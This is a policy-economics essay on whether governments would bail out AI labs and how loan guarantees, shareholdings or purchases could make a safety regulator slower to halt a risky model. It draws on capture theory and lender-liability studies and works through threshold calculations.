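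Debt could spread the damage further. Much of it comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, and these funds get their money from insurers, pension schemes and the very rich. The Open Markets Institute cites a projection that private credit will put about $800 billion into AI data centres over three years. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) adds that many of the private equity firms behind these funds also own life insurers, which take on the bad loans. If an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders. The law already provides this protection, so it doesn't depend on a decision to rescue an AI company. It would protect pensioners but not the lab, whose shareholders could lose everything.

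A government might also rescue a lab for strategic reasons. Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who argues that if winning the AI race against China is "existential", public backstops are a natural conclusion. The Open Markets Institute replies that generative AI makes too many errors for life-or-death military use. That objection has weakened as models have improved, and the institute itself notes that the American military was using Anthropic's Claude to help rank targets in the Iran war. A government that relies on a model in wartime won't want the model's supplier to shut down, whatever it thinks of the supplier's finances.

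### Could other labs take its place?

Sacks's answer in November 2025 was that the United States had at least five major labs, and "If one fails, others will take its place." Whether he is right depends on why the lab fails. If OpenAI lost its customers to Google through bad management, Google might also hire its staff and rent its data centres. But if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had fallen short of forecasts, its rivals would be in trouble too. Leicht doubts that the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's collapse, because so many companies depend on its contracts and so many investors treat it as a stand-in for AI in general. The government could then still have to decide whether to rescue the industry, even if it had refused to rescue OpenAI.

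Leicht is nevertheless sceptical that a bailout would happen, partly because labs employ so few people. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees in early 2026, according to the Open Markets Institute, while General Motors had 242,000 in 2008. Many of OpenAI's employees are also in California, which isn't a swing state.

Leicht also argues that much of the value tied up in AI would survive a crash. Some of the planned data centres don't exist yet, so cancelling them wouldn't destroy a working asset, and other companies could use the existing ones much more easily than they could convert a car factory. The Open Markets Institute is less optimistic about the chips, which wear out within a decade and lose value quickly as better ones appear. If both are right, somebody would have to put the equipment back to work soon. The institute also concludes that a bailout might need repeating after a few years,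 as the rescued chips went out of date.

Bankruptcy can keep a lab's equipment running without saving its shareholders. Under Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code, a company stops paying its old debts while it negotiates with creditors, and it usually stays in business. The Open Markets Institute argues that this works for technology companies because, unlike banks, they don't hold the money that households need to pay their bills. However, a lab that loses money every month would need new cash to keep its models online during the negotiations. If private lenders refused, the government might be the only source, as it was when it lent to General Motors and Chrysler during their bankruptcies in 2009.

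Politics also makes a rescue less likely. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, argue that Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing to save the industry. On 20 November 2026 their campaign group, the Revolving Door Project, asked the party to rule out a bailout with public money under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). Such a pledge wouldn't bind Congress, but it would embarrass any politician who broke it. From January 2027, a rescue that needs new legislation will need Democratic votes.

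### Gaining from a rescue that never comes

A lab can benefit from seeming too big to fail even if the government would let it fail. For example, it can raise money more easily, because investors and foreign partners are more willing to sign long contracts with a company if they expect the government to back it. Leicht thinks OpenAI's main aim is to seem too big to fail, because investors and customers might never trust the company again after an actual bailout.

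The other benefit is political. AI labs want help with permits, electricity and copyright, and a politician who thinks of withdrawing that help has to consider whether doing so might set off a market crash. The same worry could deter a politician from supporting strict safety rules. A politician who is sure that no rescue could get through Congress has more reason to fear a lab's collapse, and to avoid causing it, than one who expects a rescue.

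Leicht argues that the impression of government support works best when nobody states it openly. The "backstop" remark spoiled it by forcing the White House and Altman to deny that they wanted a bailout. It also made even unrelated requests from OpenAI look suspicious. A year later, it is hard to say how lasting the damage was. OpenAI has kept signing enormous contracts, but Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio suggests that lenders wanted something firmer than an unspoken promise from Washington.

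### Lockheed and the strategic rescue

American governments have both rescued and refused to rescue large companies outside banking. The Open Markets Institute's history includes these cases:

| Year | Company or industry | Main argument for a rescue | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | Penn Central railroad | Jobs and the rest of the rail network | Congress refused, and the company went bankrupt |
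| 1971 | Lockheed | National defence | $250 million in loan guarantees |
| 1979 | Chrysler | Jobs, above all in Detroit | $1.5 billion in loan guarantees |
| 2001 | Airlines | Collapse in travel after the September 11 attacks | $15 billion package |
| 2009 | General Motors and Chrysler | Jobs and suppliers | About $80 billion, counting aid that began in 2008 |

Lockheed, which the government rescued without having promised to, is the closest precedent for an AI lab. It was one of the country's largest defence manufacturers and was heavily in debt. Its supporters argued that the country needed the company itself, not that its bankruptcy would start a financial panic. Congress accepted this argument only a year after refusing to save Penn Central.

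Congress avoided naming Lockheed in the law. As Block explains, the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act was open to any business whose failure would seriously harm the economy or employment of the nation or a region. But it capped the guarantees at $250 million, the sum Lockheed wanted, and the power to issue them expired after two years. No other company received one. A future "AI resilience" fund could likewise be open to any company on paper but have only one likely applicant.

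Leicht accepts the comparison with Lockheed but thinks a crash would undermine it, because voters would ask why such an important technology had failed to meet its revenue forecasts. Lockheed was also important and couldn't pay its debts, so this objection isn't decisive. A model can be very useful to an army without earning enough to repay the loans behind it. The bigger differences are that several labs make competing models and that the sums are much larger. Lockheed's guarantees would be worth about $1.9 billion in 2026 money, whereas OpenAI planned to spend an average of $120 billion a year on infrastructure up to 2030. The Lockheed case shows that Congress will rescue a company for strategic reasons alone, but not that it would pay whatever a lab needed.

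### Help that costs no public money

Block defines a bailout as government action designed to stop an enterprise from failing. Block classes direct aid, loans and loan guarantees as overt bailouts, and tax breaks, protection from competitors and relief from regulation as covert ones. In 1983, for example, the Reagan administration restricted imports of motorcycles with engines over 700 cubic centimetres. The order didn't mention Harley-Davidson, the only American company making such engines.

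The Open Markets Institute uses this distinction to warn that AI companies may be rescued without anyone calling it a rescue. In a later article, *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, Block makes a similar prediction about bailouts in general, that indirect ones would probably continue even if Congress eliminated the overt kind. For a lab, relief from regulation could mean leniency on safety, with a regulator accepting incomplete tests, postponing a fine or letting a release go ahead. None of this would appear in the budget as a loss, and the people who bore the risk might not find out until something went wrong.

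Regulators have loosened safety rules for a struggling industry before. In 1981 the Reagan administration eased a requirement for cars to have automatic seat belts or airbags, partly because of the industry's "difficulties". The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that rescinding the requirement was arbitrary, so courts can block such relief. But they can review a formal rule change much more easily than a regulator's quiet decision not to open a case.

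The American steel industry is a better test of whether this kind of help works. In 1979 a government committee estimated that steelmakers would fall $1.7 billion to $2 billion a year short of what they needed for modernisation and pollution control. Congress responded in 1981 by letting them delay some clean-air spending for up to three years if they spent the money on modernisation. The House approved the final text by 412 votes to 4 (Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 101* (1981)), a margin that a cash bailout would probably not have won. President Reagan praised the law at the signing for providing "regulatory relief without discarding our goals" (Reagan Library (1981)).

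But the relief was worth very little. According to GAO's *The Steel Industry Compliance Extension Act Brought About Some Modernization* (1984), an assessment by Congress's auditors, only five companies took part. They committed $49 million to modernisation under the scheme, although the industry had predicted $500 million to $700 million. Some applicants had broken existing pollution agreements and didn't qualify. Others couldn't afford to modernise even with the delay. Relaxing a rule saves a company at most the cost of complying with it, and gives no new cash to a company that has run out of money.

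Safety rules for AI differ in that they may hurt a lab mainly by delaying its releases. Suppose a rule requires $30 million of tests and a three-month wait before release, and the new model would earn an extra $2 billion a month. Excusing the lab from paying for the tests would save it $30 million, but dropping the wait could bring in $6 billion. That is far more than the steelmakers got, at no cost to the treasury, but it would cover only about 18 days of infrastructure spending at OpenAI's planned rate. Forbearance could therefore help a lab that is slightly short of cash or needs a successful release to attract its next investors, but it couldn't save one that had already lost its investors' confidence. So the temptation to relax enforcement is probably strongest some time before a failure, while a small favour might still prevent it.

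Some campaigners think a covert bailout has already begun. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) applies Block's term to a bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 to speed up energy and data-centre construction. It also cites an exemption from securities rules for some data-centre debt, and a White House request on 12 November for agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. Only the liability request comes close to safety enforcement, because it could reduce what labs owe when their models are involved in a hack. The White House presented it as an update to old rules.

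Block calls such cases "mixed-motive" bailouts, in which a government wants to help a struggling industry and also has some other aim. The timing fits that description, since the liability request came a week after the sell-off, and Trump warned against regulation that would "stifle" AI a week after the request (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)). But Trump had already dismissed calls for AI regulation in September (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026)), so he would probably have given the same warning if share prices had been rising.

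## How could a financial stake make a regulator less willing to act?

When the government has a financial stake in an AI lab, halting a dangerous model protects the public but may also lose the government money. A regulator who cares about that loss will want stronger evidence of danger before acting. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) made this point about the proposed 5% stake in OpenAI, which would give the government a "vested interest" when it decided whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The strength of the effect depends on how much the government could lose and how much the regulator cares about the loss. A simple decision rule helps separate these two factors.

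### A decision rule

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to halt a new model, and that:

- p is the chance that the model will cause serious harm that the halt would prevent
- H is the size of that harm in dollars
- C is the cost of the halt to society, such as the useful work the model would have done
- L is the public money that the government expects to lose because of the halt
- w is the weight the regulator puts on that loss, from 0 (ignores it) to 1 (treats a lost public dollar like a dollar of harm)

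The regulator halts the model if

pH > C + wL

and so the lowest chance of harm at which it will act is (C + wL) ÷ H.

Say the harm would cost $200 billion and the halt would cost society $2 billion. A regulator who ignores public money will halt any model with more than a 1% chance of causing the harm. Now suppose the government has guaranteed $20 billion of the lab's debt. The halt would raise the lab's chance of default by 30 percentage points, and the government would lose 60% of the guaranteed sum in a default. The expected public loss is:

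$20 billion × 0.30 × 0.60 = $3.6 billion

If the regulator counts this loss in full, its threshold for halting a release rises from 1% to 2.8%, because ($2 billion + $3.6 billion) ÷ $200 billion = 0.028. It would then allow the release of a model with a 2% chance of causing the harm, even though the expected harm of $4 billion is twice the $2 billion that a halt would cost society.

Shares can have a larger effect. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) bases its figure on OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March 2026. If the government held that stake and a halt cut its value by a fifth, the government would lose about $8.5 billion, and a regulator who gave the loss full weight would not act below 5.3%. This comparison understates the difference, because a halt severe enough to raise a lab's default risk by 30 points would probably cut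 its share value by much more than a fifth.

The stake doesn't change the regulator's decision in clear cases. In all of these examples, the regulator would halt a model with a 10% chance of causing the harm and release one with a 0.5% chance. But tests of AI models aren't precise enough to distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so many real decisions could fall in the range where the stake matters. An outsider would also find it very hard to show that the regulator had got such a case wrong.

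Whatever the size of the harm, the stake multiplies the threshold by 1 + wL/C, which is 2.8 for the guarantee at full weight. If the harm would cost $20 trillion, the threshold would rise from 0.01% to 0.028%. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so in practice the regulator's attitude to uncertainty would determine whether it acts.

Few regulators would write down a value for w, and some laws forbid them to consider costs. The US Supreme Court held in 2001 that the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider costs when it sets national air-quality standards. Even under such a law, a stake could affect the estimate of p. An official who fears the consequences of a halt might ask for another round of tests, or accept the lab's explanation of a worrying result. If he persuades himself that a 2% risk is 0.9%, the model goes on sale, just as it would if he had openly put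 the treasury first.

### How much should a public loss count?

A regulator shouldn't count all of L, because much of it is a transfer from one group to another. When the government pays out on a guarantee, the money goes to the lab's lenders, who would otherwise have borne the loss themselves. A lab's failure also wastes real resources, such as idle chips and bankruptcy lawyers' time, but that waste is part of C and would occur even if private lenders carried all the risk. Adding the full payout to C therefore counts some of the same loss twice.

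The argument also applies to shares. If the government owns 5% of a lab and the share price falls, the other shareholders together lose nineteen times as much as the government. Rival labs that pick up the lab's customers will gain some of what the shareholders lose. A safety regulator has no better reason to protect the government's 5% than the other 95%.

Public losses should get some weight for two reasons. First, the government has to replace the money, and taxes discourage work and investment. If raising a dollar in taxes does 25 cents of damage this way, the weight w should be 0.25. Second, the lenders may be foreign, in which case a payout leaves the country, and a government that looks after only its own citizens will treat it as a real loss.

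| Government's stake | Expected public loss | Threshold at w = 0 | Threshold at w = 0.25 | Threshold at w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| $20 billion guarantee | $3.6 billion | 1% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| 5% of OpenAI's shares | $8.5 billion | 1% | 2.1% | 5.3% |

So a regulator could defend a slightly higher threshold for acting against a lab whose debts the state has guaranteed. The worry is that w will be much higher than the economics justifies.

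### How the loss reaches the regulator

A safety agency with its own staff and budget loses nothing when the finance ministry pays out on a guarantee. It will give weight to the ministry's loss only if something connects it to the ministry.

Most simply, the ministry that made the loan could press the regulator not to act. If the government circulates major decisions before announcing them, the ministry will learn about a planned halt and can object. It may also influence the regulator's budget. And it will have a precise figure to cite, because American budget rules would require officials to add the expected loss to the guarantee's recorded cost. The regulator would have to weigh a disputed estimate of a 2% risk against a $3.6 billion entry in the accounts.

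Even without pressure, a regulator may fear blame. Suppose it halts the model with the 2% risk and the lab then defaults. The government loses $12 billion, and everybody can see that the default followed the regulator's decision. The regulator would get little credit for preventing a disaster that might not have occurred anyway. If it allows the release instead, there is a 98% chance that the harm never happens.

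Blame can also push a regulator to act, since one that allowed a $200 billion disaster would be in far worse trouble than one whose restrictions led to a default. Critics say this kind of blame makes drug regulators too cautious, because the victims of a bad drug are easier to identify than the patients who died waiting for a good one. A public guarantee weakens this bias towards caution, because the public's loss from a default is easy to see. The effect is probably strongest if the lab is likely to default within a year or two and any harm would come after the official has left.

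If one minister is responsible for both the loan and the regulator, the loan can make the regulator less willing to act without anyone applying pressure. In the United States, the Commerce Department could easily end up with both jobs. Zuckerman (2026) recounts in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that President Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments in 2025 to draft plans for a national wealth fund. Commerce's standards agency also began testing labs' models for the government in 2024. If different ministers held the two jobs, the president or prime minister would still be responsible for both, but would have less time than a minister to interfere in individual cases.

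Regulators also depend on labs for information, because a lab knows more than anyone else about how it trained a model and what went wrong in testing. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) model a similar problem, in which Congress relies on an agency to find out what a company knows. The agency may learn something the company would like to hide, and can choose not to report it. Laffont and Tirole find that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, which in their model means regulation under which the industry knows much more than Congress. A lab that wants to release a risky model is in that position, since it benefits if politicians never see evidence of the risk.

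A guarantee gives the lending ministry a reason to want the regulator to stay silent too. Laffont and Tirole conclude that government should be organised to guard against this danger by reducing the stakes that interest groups have in regulation. Lending to a lab does the opposite, because it creates a new interested party inside the government. The working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making* also rejects the idea that the group willing to pay most always gets its way. If that is right, exclusive access to a lab's test results could give a ministry with a small loan more influence than a ministry with a large one.

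Finally, officials may come to share the industry's outlook. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law regulating railroads. He predicted that as the Interstate Commerce Commission aged, it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that scholars have repeatedly cited this letter as evidence that the railroads controlled the commission, although it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected. In the same book, the legal scholar James Kwak describes what he calls "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, admire them or move in the same circles.

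Lending could bring officials closer to a lab. Officials who have spent three years getting a lab's data centre financed and built will probably regard its success as partly their own, and some of them may later work for the regulator. But a regulator can admire a lab, or depend on it for information, even when the lab owes the state nothing. Closeness is therefore weak evidence that a loan has changed officials' decisions. Much better evidence would be a minister responsible for both the lending and the regulator, or a written objection from the lending ministry.

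### When permission takes the place of a loan

The economist János Kornai introduced the idea of a soft budget constraint to describe state firms under socialism, which could overspend because they expected the state to cover their losses. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, a survey by Eric Maskin and Chenggang Xu, treats this as a commitment problem, like the one that makes a government's promise never to rescue a lab hard to believe. Maskin and Xu also argue that the state's habit of renegotiating firms' finances is intrinsically tied to its close administrative relationship with them.

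Suppose a government has lent a lab $20 billion, and the lab runs out of cash. If the lab fails, the government will recover $8 billion by selling the lab's chips and buildings. If the government lends another $5 billion, the lab will survive and eventually repay $15 billion in all. The government lends again because it will then net $10 billion from this point on instead of $8 billion, even though it will have lent $25 billion and got back $15 billion. A lab that foresees this has less reason to be careful with the first $20 billion.

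Now suppose the lab is short of cash only because a regulator has halted its new model. If the regulator backs down, the government gets its $15 billion without lending anything more. Permission to release the model is therefore worth $5 billion to the lending ministry. A government may be tempted to offer any struggling company a covert bailout, but here it would also be rescuing its own loan.

The lab also has less reason to avoid a halt. An ordinary company that skips its safety tests risks bankruptcy if a regulator stops its product, but a lab that expects a new loan or a lenient decision risks much less. It may start building data centres for a model before it knows whether the model is safe, and the more it spends, the more the government stands to lose from a halt.

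However, the government can reduce its loss by making a second loan. In this example, it would be $7 billion worse off than with an approved release if the lab failed, but only $5 billion worse off if the model were halted and it lent again. A government that can easily lend more therefore stands to lose less when its regulator halts a model than one that has run out of lending authority.

The firms Kornai studied belonged to the state and usually had no other source of funding. AI labs have private investors, who may cover the cost of a halt if they still believe in the company. Kornai's theory fits a lab better once those investors are reluctant to put in more money and the state is the main lender left.

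### Is this regulatory capture?

Most of the literature on regulatory capture is about industries that set out to influence their regulators. The usual starting point is the economist George Stigler's 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, although he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can win against a much larger public because each company has a lot to gain, while each voter loses too little to pay attention.

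One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Nationally, Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned more trucks and where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances, on which trucks were less of a threat. States with better roads also had looser limits, as one would expect if governments simply wanted to protect their roads. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones.

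Stigler also argued that industries often seek protection from competitors instead of cash because a subsidy attracts new companies, until there is little left for the original ones. An industry will prefer cash only if it is hard for newcomers to enter. Training the most advanced models is extremely expensive, so Stigler's reasoning suggests that AI labs, unlike truckers, could find public guarantees well worth seeking.

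Sam Peltzman extended the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model a regulator wants political support from both producers and consumers, so it gives neither side everything it wants. It sets the price at which a slight increase would gain it as much support through higher profits as it would lose by charging consumers more. In the decision rule, w would depend on how angry people get about lost public money compared with risks to their safety, and it would change over time. Peltzman expected regulators to favour producers more in a slump and consumers more in a boom. If he is right, a government with money in AI labs would be most lenient when the labs were doing badly, which is also when a halt is most likely to cause a default.

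In Stigler's theory, politicians give an industry what it wants in return for votes and money, and the government needs no financial interest of its own. But a government that has guaranteed a lab's debts may want the lab to succeed even if the lab never lobbies anyone. The finance ministry could oppose halting the lab's model even if the lab's executives asked the regulator to halt it.

Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture excludes such a case. They say that capture occurs when regulation is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's by "the intent and action of the industry itself". To prove it, a researcher should:

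- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry meant to cause the change and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Few accusations of capture meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the closest American case is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business. According to Stigler, the board had not let any new major airline start up since its creation in 1938. But they see reason to doubt the proof even there, because they reject Stigler's method of inferring a policy's purpose from its effects. A rule can benefit an industry by accident or as a by-product of serving the public.

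Their standard needs only one change to cover a government's financial interest. A researcher would still have to say what the regulator should have done and show that it was more lenient than that, but would look for evidence that the government's possible loss influenced the decision, instead of evidence of lobbying. Leniency caused by lobbying should increase with a lab's lobbying effort, whether or not the state has lent it money, while leniency caused by the state's own interest should grow with the amount at risk and fade as the lab repays. The best test would compare two labs that lobby equally hard, only one of which has public backing.

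A lab might also use a financial stake to lobby, offering the government shares because it expects a part-owner to be lenient. Zuckerman suspects something like this, arguing that a public fund may simply protect AI companies against regulation and competition. OpenAI's offer alone doesn't show that the company had this motive. A company document that discussed softer regulation as a benefit of the deal would be evidence of intent, but a researcher would still need to show that regulation had become softer.

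Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which makes regulation so bad that the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it, from weak capture, which only reduces its benefits. A regulator with a threshold of 2.8% has a bias comparable to weak capture. It wrongly releases models with a risk between 1% and 2.8%, but it still halts riskier ones. Each halt costs society $2 billion and prevents at least $5.6 billion of expected harm, so abolishing the regulator because of its conflict of interest would make things worse.

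### Loans, shares and purchases

With a loan, as with a covert bailout, a regulator is most tempted to be lenient when a lab is fragile but could still survive. If the lab is healthy, a halt might raise its chance of default by only one percentage point. That would add $120 million to the expected loss on the $20 billion guarantee, and the regulator's threshold would rise only from 1% to 1.06%. If the lab is almost certain to default anyway, a halt can't raise the expected loss much either.

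Shareholders gain when a lab does well, so a government that owns shares has a reason to want the lab to succeed even when success involves risk. If a new model would add $100 billion to a lab's value, a government with 5% of the shares would gain $5 billion from its release. Shares also have no repayment date, so the conflict of interest can last indefinitely, whereas the conflict from a ten-year loan ends within ten years unless the government extends it. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which Washington now owns shares and says that it has no exit strategy.

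A shareholder's loss may be partly temporary. If a four-week halt lowers the share price by 10% and the price later recovers, a government that doesn't sell has lost nothing. But newspapers would report the fall on the first day, so officials might give it more weight than it deserves.

A shareholding may also affect the kind of restraint a regulator chooses. If the government fines a lab $1 billion and the lab's value falls by the same amount, a 5% stake loses $50 million while the treasury collects $1 billion. Stopping a release brings in no money. A government that owns shares might therefore let its regulator impose large fines but discourage it from stopping releases, even when only that would prevent the harm.

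Owning shares in an AI lab gives the government a conflict of interest, but voting rights could also give it some influence over safety. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of public ownership redistribute the gains from AI and which strengthen public oversight. Shares without votes can redistribute the gains, but they give officials no direct say in how the lab tests its models, and they still lose value when a regulator halts a model.

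Purchases create a different problem. Suppose a government has promised to pay $1 billion a year for computing time to run one lab's model, whether or not it uses the time, and its regulator withdraws the model for six months. The government would waste at most $500 million, which would raise the threshold only from 1% to 1.25%. The disruption to whatever the government was using the model for may matter more. If a tax office has replaced its old software with the model, or an intelligence agency relies on it to translate intercepted messages, losing it could stop important work.

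Unlike a payout on a guarantee, this disruption is a real loss to society, and the regulator should count it as part of C. But the regulator will get most of its information about the disruption from the department that uses the model, which has a strong reason to exaggerate. That department may also help judge the model's safety. WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that federal agencies may evaluate the same models for public-sector and national-security uses. An agency that has waited a year for a model might be less thorough in looking for reasons to reject it.

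A government's dependence on a lab matters much more when a regulator wants to withdraw a model already in use than when it wants to delay a new one. A tax office, for example, can keep using the old version if the new one is delayed, but has to find a replacement at once if the old one is withdrawn. A government that buys heavily from a lab may therefore be reasonably strict before release and very reluctant to act afterwards, although relying on the model also gives it a reason to want a safe one.

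## Can lending make a government stricter?

Lending can make a government stricter about accidents that would ruin an AI lab but do limited harm to anyone else. The regulator already has ample reason to prevent a catastrophe, so a loan adds little caution there, while halting the lab's work still puts public money at risk. A loan contract can also give the government rights that its regulator lacks. Those rights are strongest before the government pays out the money, and later officials can give them up, as happened under the CHIPS Act, an American programme of subsidies for chip factories.

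### Why a lender might be cautious

A lender gets back only the loan and the interest however well the borrower does, but it can lose nearly all of the loan if the borrower fails. Suppose a lab owes $20 billion and is deciding how thoroughly to test a new model. If it tests carefully, the lab will be worth $30 billion, of which lenders will get $20 billion and shareholders $10 billion. If it rushes, the lab is equally likely to be worth $48 billion or $8 billion.

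Rushing lowers the company's average value to $28 billion and the lenders' average from $20 billion to $14 billion. But it raises the shareholders' average from $10 billion to $14 billion, because they keep all of the gains and share the losses with the lenders. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) analysed the costs of such conflicts between shareholders and lenders. If the argument holds for governments, a government that has lent to the lab should want more testing than one that owns its shares.

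Private lenders seem to make companies more careful. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Operating Risk and the Rights of Lenders to Control It* describes a study by Stephen Karolyi and John Sedunov that compared companies that had only just broken a covenant (a condition of their loan) with companies that had only just kept one. A breach gives lenders bargaining power because they can threaten to demand early repayment. Companies in breach took fewer operating risks, and their chance of running into problems within a year fell by as much as 10%. The effect was larger at companies whose performance, like that of AI labs, is hard for outsiders to judge.

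A loan contract can also give a government powers that the law doesn't. Dai, Macciocchi and Morris describe environmental covenants that require a borrower to disclose or clean up pollution. A similar contract with a lab could require it to report failed safety tests, admit inspectors and get approval before training a larger model. By contrast, under a 2026 executive order, American developers can choose whether to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains.

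The Biden administration tried to use its rights as a landlord in this way. An executive order (Federal Register, 2025) directed the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal land for data centres able to train the most advanced models, and to consider each bidder's safety and security measures. Operators would also have to sign an agreement on research and evaluations with the government's AI Safety Institute, according to PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. Six months later, however, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) presented a new order on federal sites mainly as a way to speed up permits.

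A lender's power over a company helps the public only if the lender uses it to protect people other than itself, and private lenders often don't. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) studied about 2,000 American companies and found that workplace accidents rose by 22% in the year after a company broke a covenant. The paper attributes the rise to creditors' pressure to cut costs. The rise occurred only at companies that had no credit rating or were very deep in debt, and it was weaker where unions were strong. These lenders increased risks to workers, unlike those in Karolyi and Sedunov's study, who reduced risks to the company's earnings. The worst harms from an AI model would fall mostly on people outside the lab, who have even less say in its loan contracts than its employees do.

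### How much caution a loan adds

An accident can bankrupt a lab just as a halt can, and the decision rule in the previous section left this out. Take the same $20 billion guarantee, and suppose that an accident would raise the lab's chance of default by 90 percentage points. The accident would then cost the state, on top of the harm itself:

$20 billion × 0.90 × 0.60 = $10.8 billion

If the regulator counts public losses in full, an accident now costs $210.8 billion instead of $200 billion. A halt still costs $5.6 billion ($2 billion to society and $3.6 billion to the state). The regulator will therefore order a halt if the chance of harm is above 5.6 ÷ 210.8, or about 2.7%. That threshold is barely stricter than the 2.8% it would use if it ignored the accident's effect on the guarantee, and much more lenient than the 1% it would use without a guarantee.

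The finance ministry's own interest explains why the change is so small. If the ministry cared only about its guarantee, it would compare a $3.6 billion loss from a halt with a $10.8 billion loss from an accident, and would want a halt only if the chance of an accident exceeded one in three. The regulator's 2.7% is an average of the public's 1% threshold and the ministry's 33%, weighted by how much each would lose in an accident. The public would lose $200 billion, so its threshold gets most of the weight, but the ministry's is high enough that even a small weight raises the average above 1%.

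The guarantee has the opposite effect when the possible harm is small:

| Harm from the accident | Threshold without the guarantee | Threshold with the guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3 billion | 67% | 41% |
| $6 billion | 33% | 33% |
| $20 billion | 10% | 18% |
| $200 billion | 1% | 2.7% |

Below $6 billion, the guarantee makes the regulator stricter. This might happen with a model that leaked its customers' business secrets, since the customers could leave and bankrupt the lab even if the damage to the rest of society was modest. Giving public money less weight would shrink the guarantee's effect in every row but leave the break-even point at $6 billion.

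In the previous section, the guarantee raised the threshold for a healthy lab only to 1.06%. Counting the accident's cost to the state brings it back to about 1%, so lending to such a lab has no noticeable effect on how strict the regulator is.

### Making lenders pay for the harm

The 90-point figure applies only if the lab has to pay for the accident or loses its customers over it. Otherwise the loan is safe, and the lender has no financial reason to worry about accidents. Some lawmakers and courts have tried to solve this problem by making lenders liable for damage that their borrowers cannot afford to pay for.

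Making lenders liable for the harm a lab causes could make the lab less careful, as Pitchford showed in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995). Suppose a lab will have $10 billion left after repaying its lenders if there is no accident, but will go bankrupt if there is one. It has $10 billion to lose, which is its reason to be careful. If lenders become liable, they will charge more to cover the risk, perhaps $3 billion, and can collect it only if there is no accident. The lab then has only $7 billion to lose and will spend less on safety. Pitchford concluded that lenders should be liable for only part of the harm. Requiring owners to invest a minimum amount of their own money would be equally efficient.

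This result depends on lenders' knowledge and bargaining power. Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, object that Pitchford takes the owner's wealth as given, although a lender could insist on a richer owner. They also find that full liability works best if the lender can observe both the borrower's profits and its precautions. In a reply to critics, Pitchford (2001) accepts that creditors with more bargaining power would weaken the perverse effect. A government has strong bargaining power over a lab that can't borrow elsewhere, but its loan officers may be poor judges of the lab's safety tests.

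*Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) uses a 1996 American law to test which effect is stronger. Before the law, a lender in Alabama, Florida or Georgia could owe the full cost of cleaning up a borrower's polluted site merely because it could influence how the borrower handled its waste. The law limited this liability to lenders that took part in running the site. Bellon compared factories in the three states with factories elsewhere, before and after the change. When their lenders became less liable, factories increased on-site pollution by 13.7% and were 17.5% more likely to break an environmental rule.

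Production hardly changed, so the effect didn't come from factories making more goods. Chimney emissions, which the cleanup law didn't cover, didn't change either. The effect was larger at companies close to bankruptcy, which lenders have the most reason to watch. The 2026 version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* estimates that the companies cut their investment in reducing pollution by 14.7%.

A 2008 court ruling provided a test in the other direction by stopping companies from using bankruptcy to escape certain cleanup duties, which left less money for their creditors. *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) found that heavy polluters near bankruptcy then paid more to borrow and did more to prevent pollution. They released less of the chemicals covered by those duties, while their releases of other chemicals stayed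 the same.

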